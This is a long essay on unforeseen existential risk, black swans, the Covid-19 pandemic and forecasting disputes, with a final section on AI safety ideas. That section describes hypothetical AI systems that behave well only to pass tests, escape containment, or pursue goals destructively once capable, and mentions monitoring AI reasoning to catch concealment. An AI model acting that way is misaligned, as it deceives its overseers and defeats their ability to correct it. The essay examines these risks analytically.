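If people have made 1,000 major inventions and will make 100 more this century, the chance is about 9 per cent. Counting minor inventions as well hardly changes the answer, because it raises both numbers by a similar proportion. If this century brings as many inventions as all of history before it, the chance rises to about a half. To get Ord's 1 in 30, this century would have to bring only a twenty-ninth as many inventions as all of history before it.

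This is too crude to correct Ord's figure. It includes black balls that people already suspect, such as engineered viruses, and it assumes that the next inventions will resemble earlier ones. Stone tools and bronze could not have destroyed the world, so thousands of years of drawing them is weak evidence about the risk from synthetic biology. The rule also starts by treating every share of black balls, from none to all, as equally likely, which nobody has a good reason to do. The urn explains how an unforeseen catastrophe could happen but does not give its probability.

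Bostrom considers far more intrusive policing and stronger global governance as ways to survive a black ball. Both could help even if nobody knows in advance which technology it will be. But a government with that much power might become a permanent tyranny, which Ord counts as an existential catastrophe.

### How well people estimate "all other problems"

Psychologists have tested whether people can judge a catch-all category when the answer is within their knowledge. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed people a diagram that divided the possible reasons a car might fail to start into branches. The full version had seven branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine problems, vandalism and "all other problems". People estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch.

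Other groups saw a tree with three branches missing. Everything on those branches now belonged under "all other problems", so the figure for that category should have risen by the total the first group had given the three branches.

| Who judged, and what was missing from the tree | "All other problems" on the full tree | On the shortened tree | Figure needed to cover the missing branches |
|---|---|---|---|
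| Students; starting system, ignition and vandalism | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students; battery, fuel system and other engine problems | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics; starting system, ignition and vandalism | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The students who were shown no branch for the battery must have known that batteries go flat, yet they gave the catch-all little more than a third of the probability it should have had. Experienced mechanics did better but still gave it only about half. Both groups spread most of the missing probability across the branches they were shown.

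They might have had a sensible reason, since a person who trusts whoever drew the tree will expect it to show the main causes and so think the rest are rare. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees?*, tested this by changing how credible the tree seemed. Credibility did not explain the low estimates. People gave them mainly because they failed to think of the missing faults, and partly because they were unsure which branch a fault belonged to.

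Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler built a general account of such errors, support theory, in 1994. They proposed that people judge a description of an event, and that a more detailed description brings more evidence to mind. If *s(A)* is the support a person finds for hypothesis *A*, and *B* is the alternative, the judged probability of *A* is

$$\frac{s(A)}{s(A)+s(B)}.$$

Splitting *A* into named parts usually increases its total support. In one of their studies, students estimated, on average, a 58 per cent chance that a random death was due to natural causes. Other students estimated the parts separately and gave 22 per cent to heart disease, 18 per cent to cancer and 33 per cent to other natural causes, for a total of 73 per cent.

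These findings suggest that an estimate for the catch-all category in a list of existential risks will probably be too low, because nothing in it comes to mind, while a long list of vividly named disasters will probably make the total too high. They don't justify simply doubling or tripling Ord's 1 in 30 to correct for a low catch-all, because Ord, unlike the students, was deliberately trying to allow for risks he could not name. The experiments also concern faults that people knew about but forgot, so they provide no measure of dangers that nobody knows about.

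### What surveys leave unexplained

Another way to look for a catch-all is to ask people for the total risk as well as for each named danger, and see what is left over. Anders Sandberg and Bostrom did this in an informal survey at a 2008 conference in Oxford on global catastrophic risks. The Forecasting Research Institute did it on a larger scale in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, with 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting world events. These are the median estimates for human extinction by 2100:

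| Group | Total risk | Sum of the named risks | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford conference, 2008 | 19% | 16.6% | 2.4 points |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | 6% | 4.6% | 1.4 points |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5 points |

The named risks in 2008 were AI, nanotechnology, war, pandemics and nuclear terrorism. The tournament sums include AI, engineered diseases and nuclear war, but omit natural causes because their medians were tiny.

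The last column can't be read as the respondents' estimate of unforeseen risk, although its first two figures are close to Ord's, because the medians for separate risks need not add up to the median total. Suppose three people each see a 3 per cent risk of extinction, one entirely from AI, one from nuclear war and one from disease. The median for each named danger is zero and the median total is 3 per cent, so subtraction leaves the full 3 per cent even though none of the three believes in any unforeseen danger. The experts' figures have the further problem that different specialists answered about different risks.

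Extinction is also a narrower category than existential catastrophe. Even allowing for that, the superforecasters' total of 1 per cent is less than a third of the probability Ord gives to unforeseen risks alone, so anyone who accepts their total has to reject his estimate.

Michael Dickens (2020), in *The Importance of Unknown Existential Risks*, found only one direct estimate of unforeseen existential risk besides Ord's. In a 2015 report, Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong put the risk from "unknown consequences" at 0.1 per cent over a century, a thirty-third of Ord's figure. But excluding AI, unknown risks make up about three-quarters of their total, compared with 37 per cent of Ord's. They put the risk from AI at anywhere from 0 to 10 per cent.

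### Dickens's case for a larger share

Dickens argued that unknown risks may matter more than any known one, though he was no more than 50 per cent confident in this. He started from a pattern in Ord's table. The natural dangers people have always faced are the least likely to end humanity, those that arrived in the twentieth century are more likely, and those that depend on future technology are the most likely. If the pattern continues, the worst dangers are ones nobody has discovered.

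Dickens considers another possible explanation for the pattern, which is that new dangers may look worse because people have had less time to find evidence against them. Ord gave the example of asteroids. Someone who thought only about the violence of an impact might consider it a very plausible way for humanity to end, until he noticed that no impact had wiped out humanity in 2,000 centuries. Dickens is not persuaded, because modern technology is unlike anything in those centuries. But his pattern comes from one man's subjective estimates, so it cannot be independent evidence that Ord's catch-all is too low.

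Nuclear weapons show how hard it is to draw lessons from this history. For almost forty years after 1945, people feared that a nuclear war might end humanity, but they didn't know about nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities would block the sun. Dickens takes this as a sign that some technology already in use may be able to destroy civilization in a way nobody has noticed. A reader replied that people had also worried about nuclear dangers that turned out not to be real. Before the first atomic test, for example, some physicists feared that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, which later proved impossible.

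Dickens separates dangers that are already possible from those that would require future technology. He suggests looking harder for the first kind but doubts that this would reveal the second. Another comment on his essay disputes the second point, noting that people identified the risks from AI, nanotechnology and engineered diseases well before the technology existed. That is a good objection, and Bostrom's list supports it.

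He also tried to draw up a complete classification of risks, to show that the known ones might cover everything. He gave up after about a dozen categories, such as "extinction via global loss of motivation to reproduce". Categories that broad can cover almost any disaster but don't help prevent one, and categories narrow enough to be useful can miss some disasters.

The strongest reason Dickens gives for caring less about unknown risks is AI. A superintelligent system might take control of the future away from humanity, and few other inventions could do that. If it were friendly, it might also prevent most other dangers. He reports that Ord went no higher than 1 in 30 because he expected the world to be trying harder to deal with new dangers by the time they appear. Dickens replies that this doesn't justify neglecting unknown risks, because the world might make that effort only if people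 worry about them now.

### How much the number is worth

Michael Aird (2020), in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, was surprised by how high Ord's estimates for unforeseen and "other" risks were compared with the rest, although he had no firm opinion about the right figures. He was more critical of the claim that each number could be off by a factor of three, which seemed to him remarkably certain for this subject. He thought that even after years of research a person might not know how many zeros to put in an estimate.

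A commenter on Aird's post argued that asking whether the estimates were accurate was basically meaningless. If a forecaster gives a hundred events a 30 per cent chance each, about thirty should happen, but nobody can observe a hundred centuries to check Ord's table. At best, one could test Ord on other questions and hope that his skill carried over. The overconfidence of the students and physicists in the earlier studies is a reason to be cautious about that, particularly for a category whose contents the forecaster cannot describe.

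Other critics think the numbers are too high. Fodor argues that Ord overestimates the risks from AI and engineered pandemics. In a series of essays, *Exaggerating the Risks*, the philosopher David Thorstad makes a similar case at length and argues that the evidence for such estimates is thin. Both criticisms affect the catch-all, though it isn't their main target. The argument from 1930 relies on AI and engineered pandemics being large risks that earlier scientists would have missed. If these risks turn out to be small, the scientists would have missed much less.

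Whether the figure is nearer 1 in 30 or 1 in 1,000 matters for decisions. At 1 in 1,000, the case for concentrating on AI and pandemics would be much stronger. Aird thought that if Ord's numbers are roughly right, some money and careers should shift towards work that helps with many dangers at once, such as improving how institutions make decisions. Ord writes that people "cannot directly work on" unforeseen risks but may lower them by building a world that takes its future seriously. Dickens agrees that general robustness is the obvious response, but adds that known risks are easier to reduce and that the world neglects those too.

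Ord reviewed his estimates in February 2024 in a talk called *The Precipice Revisited*. He thought the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear war had risen, while the news on pandemics and AI was mixed. He said none of the numbers had "moved that far". He did not discuss his estimate of unforeseen risk, which is hard to revise in this way because news about a named danger has little bearing on it.

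In December 2024, four years after Ord published his estimate, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* about "mirror bacteria", organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that all known life uses. Nobody can make them yet. If someone did, the immune systems of people, animals and plants might fail to recognize them, and the natural enemies of ordinary bacteria might be unable to attack them. Some of the scientists had been working towards mirror life before they saw the danger.

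It is unclear whether mirror bacteria count as an unforeseen risk that came to light or as another kind of engineered pandemic, and this affects any attempt to check Ord's catch-all estimate by counting discoveries. Russo and Kolzow found the same kind of ambiguity about car faults. If mirror bacteria count as unforeseen, their probability should move from the unforeseen row to a row of their own. This need not change the total of 1 in 6, which should rise only if such discoveries come more often, or look more dangerous, than Ord allowed for.

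## 2020 to 2024: Covid-19 as a test of the black swan idea

Covid-19 is hard to classify for the same reason as mirror bacteria, because people had long expected a pandemic but not this one. *A retrospective assessment of COVID-19 model performance in the USA* cites a World Health Organization estimate of about 15 million excess deaths (deaths above the number expected in normal years) in 2020 and 2021. Thomas (2024) reported more than 235,000 deaths involving Covid in the United Kingdom by the end of 2023 in *Government failed public by preparing for wrong pandemic*.

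Many commentators called the pandemic a black swan, which irritated Taleb. "It was a white swan," he told Bloomberg, meaning an event with an extreme impact that was almost certain to happen eventually (quoted in Mothership's *Black Swan author Nassim Taleb says Covid-19 pandemic not Black Swan event*, 2020). He counted the attacks of 11 September 2001 as a black swan, but thought companies had no excuse for being unprepared for a pandemic. He said in The New Yorker's *The Pandemic Isn’t a Black Swan but a Portent* that he had not written his book to supply "a cliché for any bad thing that surprises us".

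The written record supports him. The Conversation's *Coronavirus is significant but is it a true black swan event* quotes a journalist who said hundreds of health experts had published warnings in recent years. The economist John Kay had co-written a book, due out on 5 March 2020, that told readers to expect an epidemic from "a virus which does not yet exist".

But whether an event is a black swan depends on the observer, as Taleb insists, so the pandemic could be a white swan for epidemiologists and a black swan for a restaurant owner who had never thought about pandemics. Taleb's "white swan" label makes most sense as a judgment about governments and large companies, which had read the warnings or could have.

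### Planning for the wrong disease

Governments had listed a pandemic in official risk registers, which set out the emergencies a country should prepare for. The British government had planned mainly for influenza. Ireland (2024) reported in *UK Government ‘failed citizens’ with lack of preparation for COVID-19 pandemic* that Baroness Hallett, who chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, concluded that the country had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". Her first report, published in July 2024, also criticized the government for failing to treat Covid as an emergency affecting the whole system. According to Civil Service World's *Covid inquiry groupthink and churn fuelled UK governments poor pandemic response*, some former ministers, including David Cameron, told the inquiry that groupthink was part of the problem, but other senior figures did not.

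Planners had good reason to put influenza first. It had killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and caused several smaller pandemics since. Covid is caused by a coronavirus, and the two earlier outbreaks of deadly coronaviruses, SARS and MERS, had each killed fewer than 1,000 people. But planners mistakenly treated the most likely kind of pandemic as the only kind. If they had thought influenza 80 per cent likely to cause the next one, a plan that worked only for influenza would still have had a one-in-five chance of being wrong.

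SARS and MERS also show that a coronavirus pandemic was conceivable. Scientists knew that these viruses could pass from person to person and kill, so a government that left them out of its plans had underrated a known danger. The response to Covid was harder to foresee. Few people outside China expected governments to order whole populations to stay at home, and planners had not prepared for the effects on schools, courts and businesses.

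Whether people foresaw the pandemic therefore depends on how much detail the description includes. Nobody can predict the exact form and timing of any disaster, so failing to predict this exact virus in this exact year can't be what makes the pandemic a black swan. A more useful test is whether the missing detail would have changed the preparations. Knowing which city the virus would emerge in would have made little difference to a British hospital, but knowing that influenza drugs would not work against it would have mattered a great deal.

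### The warning of January 2020

Taleb himself had warned about the virus before most governments acted. On 26 January 2020, weeks before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic, Norman, Bar-Yam and Taleb (2020), in *Systemic risk of pandemic via novel pathogens*, called for immediate limits on travel. China had already restricted the movement of tens of millions of people, but the virus had reached many other countries. They also urged people to cut their contacts drastically, because mass infection would quickly make it impossible to trace contacts and isolate individual patients effectively.

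Norman and colleagues thought early figures would make the disease look milder than it was, because deaths lag behind cases and a few "superspreaders" can cause a large share of infections. Suppose 99 out of 100 infected people each infect one other person, and the hundredth infects 100. Each case then causes about two more on average, so new infections double with each round. But a study of 50 cases has about a 60 per cent chance of including no superspreader, in which case the outbreak would appear not to be growing.

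Their advice not to wait for certainty was sound. They also pointed out that temperature checks at ports might fail if people without symptoms could spread the virus. But they went too far in claiming that practically all the uncertainty made the problem potentially worse. Early counts also miss mild cases, which makes a disease look deadlier than it is.

The weakest part of the note is its use of the precautionary principle, Taleb's rule against risking ruin. Norman and colleagues warned that failing to restrict movement would "eventually cost everything", in this pandemic or a later one. Covid killed about 0.2 per cent of the world's population in two years, a catastrophe but far from ruin. The case for early travel limits did not depend on that claim. A fair chance of preventing even a small part of the harm that followed would have justified a few weeks of restrictions, though nobody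 can be sure they would have worked.

### Preparedness scores and death rates

The pandemic also tested attempts to measure how ready each country was. The Global Health Security Index, published in October 2019, scored countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks, along with the strength of their health systems and other factors. If these abilities protect people, countries with higher scores should have had lower death rates.

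Early studies did not find this. Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, found that neither of two preparedness scores correlated with mortality or with how quickly countries detected and responded to the disease. *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses* reached a similar conclusion for the mostly rich countries of the OECD. According to *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, most published tests found that the index had failed, and several found higher mortality in countries with higher scores.

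Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, compared preparedness scores with deaths per person in the United Kingdom and major European Union countries, and found that the relationship reversed as the pandemic went on. Early in the pandemic the correlation was 0.52, so countries rated as better prepared tended to have more deaths. By the end of 2020 there was no correlation, and by July 2021 it was −0.55, so differences in the scores could account for about 30 per cent of the variation in death rates.

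The reversal is a reason to distrust results from any single date. The virus may have reached rich countries with busy airports early, and these countries also have older populations and more complete death records. They could also buy vaccines first, which might explain the later improvement. A correlation among a small group of European countries cannot separate these causes.

Counting excess deaths avoids some of the problems with records, and *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (2026) does this for 2020 to 2024. However, it measures preparedness with the 2021 edition of the index, so a country's score might partly reflect what it did after the pandemic began.

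The studies show that a high score did not guarantee a low death rate in the first months, when governments had to decide whether to use the capacity they had. Even a country with excellent laboratories could act too late, so the studies don't show that preparation is useless.

### The death tolls of past epidemics

Taleb's case for acting early rests partly on how deadly epidemics have been. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) lists 72 epidemics that each killed more than 1,000 people, from the Plague of Athens in 429 BC to the first months of Covid. The median death toll was 76,000, but the average was 4.9 million. The Black Death accounts for 39 per cent of the deaths on the list, and adding the Plague of Justinian and the 1918 influenza brings the share to nearly three-quarters.

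Cirillo and Taleb used the method they had applied to wars. They fitted the tail of the distribution to the 25 epidemics with more than about 200,000 deaths and got an exponent of about 0.62, low enough to make the average death toll infinite if deaths had no limit. With a limit of 7.7 billion, the world's population in 2020, they estimated a true average of 20.1 million deaths for epidemics in this group, compared with a recorded average of 13.9 million.

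As with wars, Cirillo and Taleb allowed for unreliable records. They made 10,000 copies of the data in which each death toll varied at random by up to 20 per cent, and another 10,000 that left out between one and seven epidemics. The exponent consistently stayed below 1. But these tests reuse the same history, so they can't show how different the next 2,500 years might be. The standard error is a better guide, and it is consistent with an exponent anywhere from about 0.4 to 1.7. Cirillo and Taleb concede in a footnote that more data might make the average finite, though they prefer to treat it as infinite.

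*Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, by the physicist Álvaro Corral (2020), questioned whether the tail follows a power law. Corral fitted the same data to a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the death toll follows a bell curve. This distribution also produces huge extremes, but its average is finite. When he simulated 72 epidemics from it, he could not distinguish their statistics from those of the real ones. A power law described the 21 largest epidemics adequately, but the log-normal fitted significantly better once he included smaller ones. The power law's exponent also kept rising as he raised the minimum death toll, which should not happen if the tail follows a single power law.

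Corral's criticism undermines the claim that the average death toll is infinite. But even with deaths capped at 7.7 billion per epidemic, his fitted curve implies an average of about 14 million, nearly three times the recorded average of 4.9 million. Both models therefore suggest that past averages underestimate future losses.

### Why the Covid forecasts failed

The epidemiologist John Ioannidis was more worried about acting on bad information. In March 2020 he warned that governments were making decisions "without reliable data", and in June he and two co-authors argued that Covid forecasting had failed. *The system-wide effects of dispatch, response and operational performance* quotes their reasons, which include poor data, wrong assumptions, a lack of transparency and groupthink.

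Later evaluations support their complaint about accuracy. *Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models* found that around two-thirds of the case models listed by the main American public health agency did no better than assuming that the number of cases would stay the same. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* examined about 9.7 million forecasts that 24 teams made one to four weeks ahead. Combining several models worked best. But ranges that should have contained the true figure 95 per cent of the time did so less than half the time when cases were rising in the winter of 2020 and in the Delta and Omicron waves, which was when hospitals most needed reliable forecasts.

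Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, agreed that the forecasts had missed but thought that nobody should have been forecasting a single number in the first place. One reason is that small errors in a growth rate become enormous errors in the total. Suppose an outbreak starts with 100 cases and grows for 30 days:

| Daily growth | Cases after 30 days |
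|---|---|
| 10% | 1,700 |
| 20% | 24,000 |
| 30% | 262,000 |

If growth rates of 10 and 30 per cent are equally likely, the average rate is 20 per cent, but the average outcome is about 132,000 cases, more than five times what a forecast using that average rate would give. Forecasting a range of outcomes would be better, though the statistician Andrew Gelman, whom Taleb and colleagues quote, called such forecasts "really hard".

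They also rejected a comparison between Covid and driving. Ioannidis and others had estimated that, in most of the badly affected places they studied, the daily risk of death for someone under 65 was like that of driving between 13 and 101 miles a day. Even if this were true for one person, an infected person can infect others, while a fatal car crash does not cause more crashes among the victim's friends. A disease that is a small risk to each person can therefore become a large risk to a country within weeks.

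Ioannidis and his co-authors accused Cirillo and Taleb of selection bias, saying that millions of outbreaks with only a few deaths must have gone unrecorded. The objection fails because leaving out small outbreaks does not change how death tolls are distributed among the largest ones.

Ioannidis has a stronger case about the harm that acting without data can do. Taleb and colleagues replied that uncertainty should make people more cautious, just as a passenger who doubts the pilot's skill gets off the plane. But closing schools for months, unlike getting off a plane, does a great deal of harm, and the size of that harm is also uncertain. Taleb and colleagues partly accepted this. They blamed lockdowns on the neglect of cheaper measures, such as quarantining travellers, preventing superspreader events and wearing masks. They also argued that government orders did not cause all the damage to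 business, because customers would have stayed away from restaurants anyway, as many did in Sweden.

### Tetlock's defence of forecasting

In the same paper, Taleb and colleagues attacked the psychologist Philip Tetlock's programme for finding and training superforecasters. They called it a masquerade because it used competitions on yes-or-no questions to assess extreme risks. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, replied that the programme had never been meant to assess such risks. American intelligence agencies had sponsored the tournaments to improve their analysts' answers to questions that events would soon settle. On more than 400 such questions over four years, Tetlock's teams had error scores 25 to 70 per cent lower than their competitors'.

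Tetlock and colleagues argued that societies need both better forecasts and protection against disaster. A government that wants to catch every real threat will respond to many false alarms, and skilled forecasters can reduce the number. They illustrated this with rough figures:

| Share of real threats caught | False alarms with superforecasters | False alarms with ordinary forecasters |
|---|---|---|
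| 50% | 16% | 31% |
| 84% | 50% | 67% |
| 99% | 90% | 96% |

The last two columns give the share of harmless cases that set off an alarm. Skill helps at every level, but it helps less when a government wants to miss almost nothing, as Taleb recommends for ruinous risks.

Tetlock and colleagues were more persuasive about choosing which threats to take seriously. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo had conceded that some claims of risk are frivolous, but judging which ones takes at least a rough sense of how likely each threat is. Without such estimates, anyone with a frightening story could block a new crop or a particle collider. Preparing for everything would also cost too much.

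### The same forecast with different losses

The reply came from Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*. They argued that skill at estimating whether a loss will exceed some threshold tells a decision-maker little about how large the loss will be. If *X* is the loss and *K* the threshold, the expected loss from events above the threshold is

$$K\,P(X>K) + \int_K^\infty P(X>x)\,dx.$$

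The first term is the threshold multiplied by the probability of passing it. The second adds the amount by which losses exceed the threshold, and a yes-or-no forecast leaves it out. *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (Taleb, 2019) showed that with a power-law tail, the total is *a*/(*a* − 1) times the first term if the tail exponent *a* is above 1.

Suppose a forecaster correctly gives a 10 per cent chance that an epidemic will kill more than a million people in the next decade. Multiplying the two numbers suggests 100,000 expected deaths. The true figure depends on the tail, even if no epidemic can kill more than 8 billion people:

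| Tail exponent | Average deaths if the toll passes 1 million | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 million | 150,000 |
| 2 | 2 million | 200,000 |
| 1.5 | 3 million | 300,000 |
| 0.62 | 78 million | 7.8 million |

The forecast is equally good in every row, but the expected deaths differ by a factor of more than 50. Expected deaths can rise even when the probability falls. If the chance of passing a million deaths fell from 10 to 5 per cent and the exponent fell from 2 to 0.62, the expected deaths would rise from 200,000 to 3.9 million.

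Taleb and colleagues then asked whether raising the estimated chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15 to 17 per cent would make any practical difference. Tetlock and colleagues had asked a similar question about a president who raised his estimate of a pandemic in 2020 from 1 to 10 per cent after intelligence briefings. The answer depends on what the forecast is for. A stockpile of medical supplies that cost 5 billion dollars and would save 100 billion in a pandemic would be worth buying only if the chance of a pandemic were above 5 per cent. The president's new estimate would therefore change the decision, but a move from 15 to 17 per cent would not.

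But the 100 billion is also an estimate. If the tail is so fat that the stockpile would save a trillion dollars on average in a pandemic, it is worth buying even if the chance of one is 1 per cent, and the president does not need the better forecast. Taleb is therefore right that the possible size of a disaster can be enough to justify a precaution, though probability still matters when precautions are expensive, as Tetlock argues.

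The rest of the exchange was less useful. Tetlock and his colleagues challenged Taleb to publish the results of his investment strategies, and Taleb's side asked why the forecasters were not rich if they were so good at forecasting.

### Rare events in forecasting tournaments

Tetlock's tournaments show that some people are consistently better than others at predicting events in the near future. This could help in a pandemic, since a forecaster might predict whether a new virus will spread to a dozen countries within a month. But the organizers chose questions about events that experts gave a 10 to 90 per cent chance of happening. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had tested whether the same people could adapt to much rarer events, and that there were good statistical reasons to expect their advantage to shrink.

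Such a test would be difficult. Tournaments usually use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Suppose a tournament asks about 400 unrelated disasters, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance. A careful forecaster gives each the correct probability, and a careless one says they are all impossible. There is a 67 per cent chance that no disaster happens, in which case the careless forecaster gets a perfect score and wins. If one does happen, the careful forecaster wins, but scores less than 0.2 per cent better.

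Tetlock and colleagues suggest a logarithmic score, which would heavily penalize forecasters for calling something impossible that then happened. This is a better rule, but it makes no difference until a disaster occurs. They admit that it might take centuries to find out who judges such risks well. The existential-risk tournament of 2022 collected estimates for the rest of the century, so nobody can score them yet.

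### Specific plans and general capacity

Covid is a good argument against preparing for only one disease, but it does little to justify giving up specific plans altogether. Influenza drugs help only against influenza, whereas masks, spare hospital beds and trained contact tracers help against many infections. But a government still needs a list of dangers to decide that preparing for contagious disease is worth the money.

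People used general measures of this kind before anyone knew that bacteria caused plague. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo describe the quarantine stations along the border between the Habsburg and Ottoman empires. In the 1830s, ordinary travellers had to wait there for nine days and merchants for fifteen, even when no particular disease threatened. The wait could stop an infection without anyone knowing its cause, as long as symptoms appeared within that time.

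Early death rates in some highly rated countries suggest that capacity also has to be ready for use. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) recommended a national pandemic exercise at least every three years and an independent body responsible for preparedness. In her *Statement by the Chair on the Module 1 Report* (2024), Hallett said that there would be another pandemic. The exercises would reveal more if each used a different kind of disease, including some the current plan did not cover.

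Specific knowledge becomes essential once the disease arrives, because a vaccine has to match the virus. Quarantine and masks can slow an unidentified infection, and the time they gain is most valuable if laboratories are ready to use it.

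## 2015 to 2026: How AI researchers took up the two concepts

Unlike a virus, an AI system might plan ways around the measures people use to control it, including ways they had never thought of. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015), an American writer on the dangers of AI, named this difficulty in *Cognitive uncontainability*. He calls an agent cognitively uncontainable when people cannot hold all its possible strategies in their minds, and so cannot predict precisely what it can and cannot do.

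His example is a novice playing a strong chess program. The novice cannot list the moves the program might find, because if he could predict each one, he could play just as well himself. But he can predict that he will lose, and he knows that the program will not upset the board. The program is therefore uncontainable on the chessboard but easy to contain in the wider world.

Some games are simple enough for people to know every strategy. Even a perfect player of noughts and crosses can only draw against someone who knows the basics. But Yudkowsky warns that every computer is also part of the real world. He imagines a noughts-and-crosses program that uses its circuits as a radio transmitter, gets onto the internet and pays a bystander to punch its opponent.

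In the strong form of uncontainability, people would not recognize a winning strategy even if they saw it in advance. Someone in the eleventh century who wanted to cool a house would understand a plan to run river water over nearby surfaces, but would not recognize a sketch of an air conditioner as a solution, because they would not know the facts that make it work.

This comes close to Banks's outside-context problem, since it combines a missing concept with a gap in ability. But people already have the concept of a dangerous machine, so they would be more like the headman of Miho, who knew what a flood was but had no way to work out what had caused this one.

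### Two barrels

Yudkowsky's other term, "context disaster", describes a system that behaves well in testing and badly once conditions change. He explains it with two barrels.

Suppose an inspector draws 3,000 balls at random from a large barrel and finds no black ones. If one ball in 1,000 were black, she would have only about a 5 per cent chance of finding none, so she can be fairly confident that black balls are rarer than that. She has learned nothing about a second barrel unless she has reason to think it resembles the first. Testing an AI system while it is weak and then relying on it once it is far more capable is like sampling the first barrel and then drawing from the second.

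Anyone can imagine that two barrels differ, so the argument about AI needs particular reasons to expect a difference. Nobody can prove that electrons will have the same mass next year, for example, but physicists have no particular reason to expect a change. Yudkowsky offers several reasons in the case of AI.

One is that a more capable system has more options. A system designed to produce smiles might make people happy in every test because it has no better method. If it later learned to build molecules to order, it could produce far more smiles by covering planets with microscopic smiling faces.

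A system might also behave well in order to pass the test. Suppose a stranger promises to give you a billion dollars on Wednesday, in a transaction that would let a con man steal ten billion instead. Asking him for five-dollar bills on Tuesday would not show whether he is honest, because a con man would hand them over too. If there was a 10 per cent chance that he was a con man before the first bill, there is still a 10 per cent chance after the hundredth. The turkey's thousand meals were uninformative for the same reason, although the farmer was not feeding it to gain its trust.

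Finally, a system's reasoning might break down as it became able to consider stranger possibilities. It might start basing its decisions on tiny probabilities of enormous outcomes that it couldn't have thought of during testing.

The philosopher John Danaher worried that on this view no amount of evidence could rule out a later betrayal. Yudkowsky agreed that short-term good behaviour could not rule it out, and suggested looking for other kinds of evidence. For example, developers could monitor a system's reasoning and keep a permanent record, so that they would catch its first intention to hide something. This would help only if they could read the reasoning correctly.

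These arguments are meant as a list of foreseeable failures, so a context disaster, despite its name, is not an outside-context problem for people who know them. People who find the arguments convincing should rate their surprise at such a failure at about 1 on a scale from 1 to 10.

### Kolt's algorithmic black swans

Other researchers borrowed Taleb's term. In 2021, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, by Dan Hendrycks and three colleagues, listed resilience to black swans as an open problem in machine learning. In *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2024; working paper 2023), the legal scholar Noam Kolt extended the idea from single systems to whole societies.

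Kolt argues that because progress in AI is hard to predict, so is the harm it could cause. One model went from failing at logic and mathematics questions to near-perfect accuracy merely because researchers trained it for longer. A dangerous ability can also go unnoticed if nobody tests for it. Researchers who adapted a drug-discovery model found that it could design 40,000 chemical warfare agents in six hours. If thousands of products depend on one general-purpose model, a single flaw in the model could affect them all.

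He does not expect companies to deal with this unprompted, since they suffer little of the harm when it is spread across society. He also found gaps in the regulations governments were proposing. One draft of the European Union's AI Act would have excused the provider of a general-purpose system if its instructions told users to avoid high-risk uses. The final Act, however, adopted in 2024, imposes separate duties on developers of general-purpose models.

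Kolt's remedy, "algorithmic preparedness", has five principles:

| Principle | Examples of what regulators could do |
|---|---|
| Anticipate large-scale harm | Protect and reward employees who report dangers |
| Use varied measures that will not all fail together | Have chip makers vet their customers, and let private auditors compete |
| Make regulation able to grow with AI | Develop automated ways to audit automated decisions |
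| Keep testing new rules | Pay people who find flaws, and compare the results with existing reporting schemes |
| Give more weight to the worst outcomes | Choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad |

He describes the payments for finding flaws as an experiment. Regulators would randomly assign participants different rewards, then plant flaws in several systems and see whether anyone found them. This is a better test than most regulations get, but regulators could plant only flaws they could think of.

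The fifth principle draws on Cass Sunstein's account of the maximin rule, which he recommends in some cases of Knightian uncertainty. Suppose a safety regulation would cut the worst loss anyone has imagined from 1 trillion dollars to 200 billion. Maximin favours the regulation, however unlikely that loss is. If somebody then points out that the regulation might delay a tool needed to prevent a 2-trillion-dollar disaster, maximin favours having no regulation. The method avoids probabilities, but its result depends on which disasters people have thought of. Kolt warns that neither regulating nor holding back is safe by default.

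In *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, Fry (2025) makes a related criticism of the AI Act, which sorts systems by the risk they pose. Fry argues that "risk" is the wrong word for some technologies because nobody can calculate the probability or the size of the harm.

Kolt also uses "black swan" loosely. He applies it to Covid-19, which Taleb called a white swan, and most of his own examples are grey swans, since he can describe them in advance. Still, some of his measures also apply to dangers he doesn't list. For example, an employee who notices a danger that no regulator has imagined can report it as easily as a familiar one.

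### The antifragile-AI paper

Jin and Lee (2025), in *Position*, a paper for a machine-learning conference, define a black swan mathematically. They use a Markov decision process, a standard framework in which a system's actions move it from one state to another and bring rewards or losses. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Developers choose the policy that looks best in their model of the world, but that model may be wrong about probabilities or about how bad some states are.

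Let *V* be a policy's average value in the real world, *π*\* the policy that is truly best, and *π*† the one that looks best in the model. The robustness gap is

$$\Delta = V(\pi^*) - V(\pi^\dagger),$$

and a black swan occurs when this gap is large.

Suppose a delivery robot can take the main road or a shortcut across a railway line. The main road earns 8 dollars a trip. The shortcut earns 10 dollars on 99 trips out of 100, but on the other trip a train hits the robot, which costs 1,000 dollars. The robot's model treats a collision as impossible.

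| Route | Average value in the model | Average value in the world |
|---|---|---|
| Main road | 8 | 8 |
| Short cut | 10 | −0.1 |

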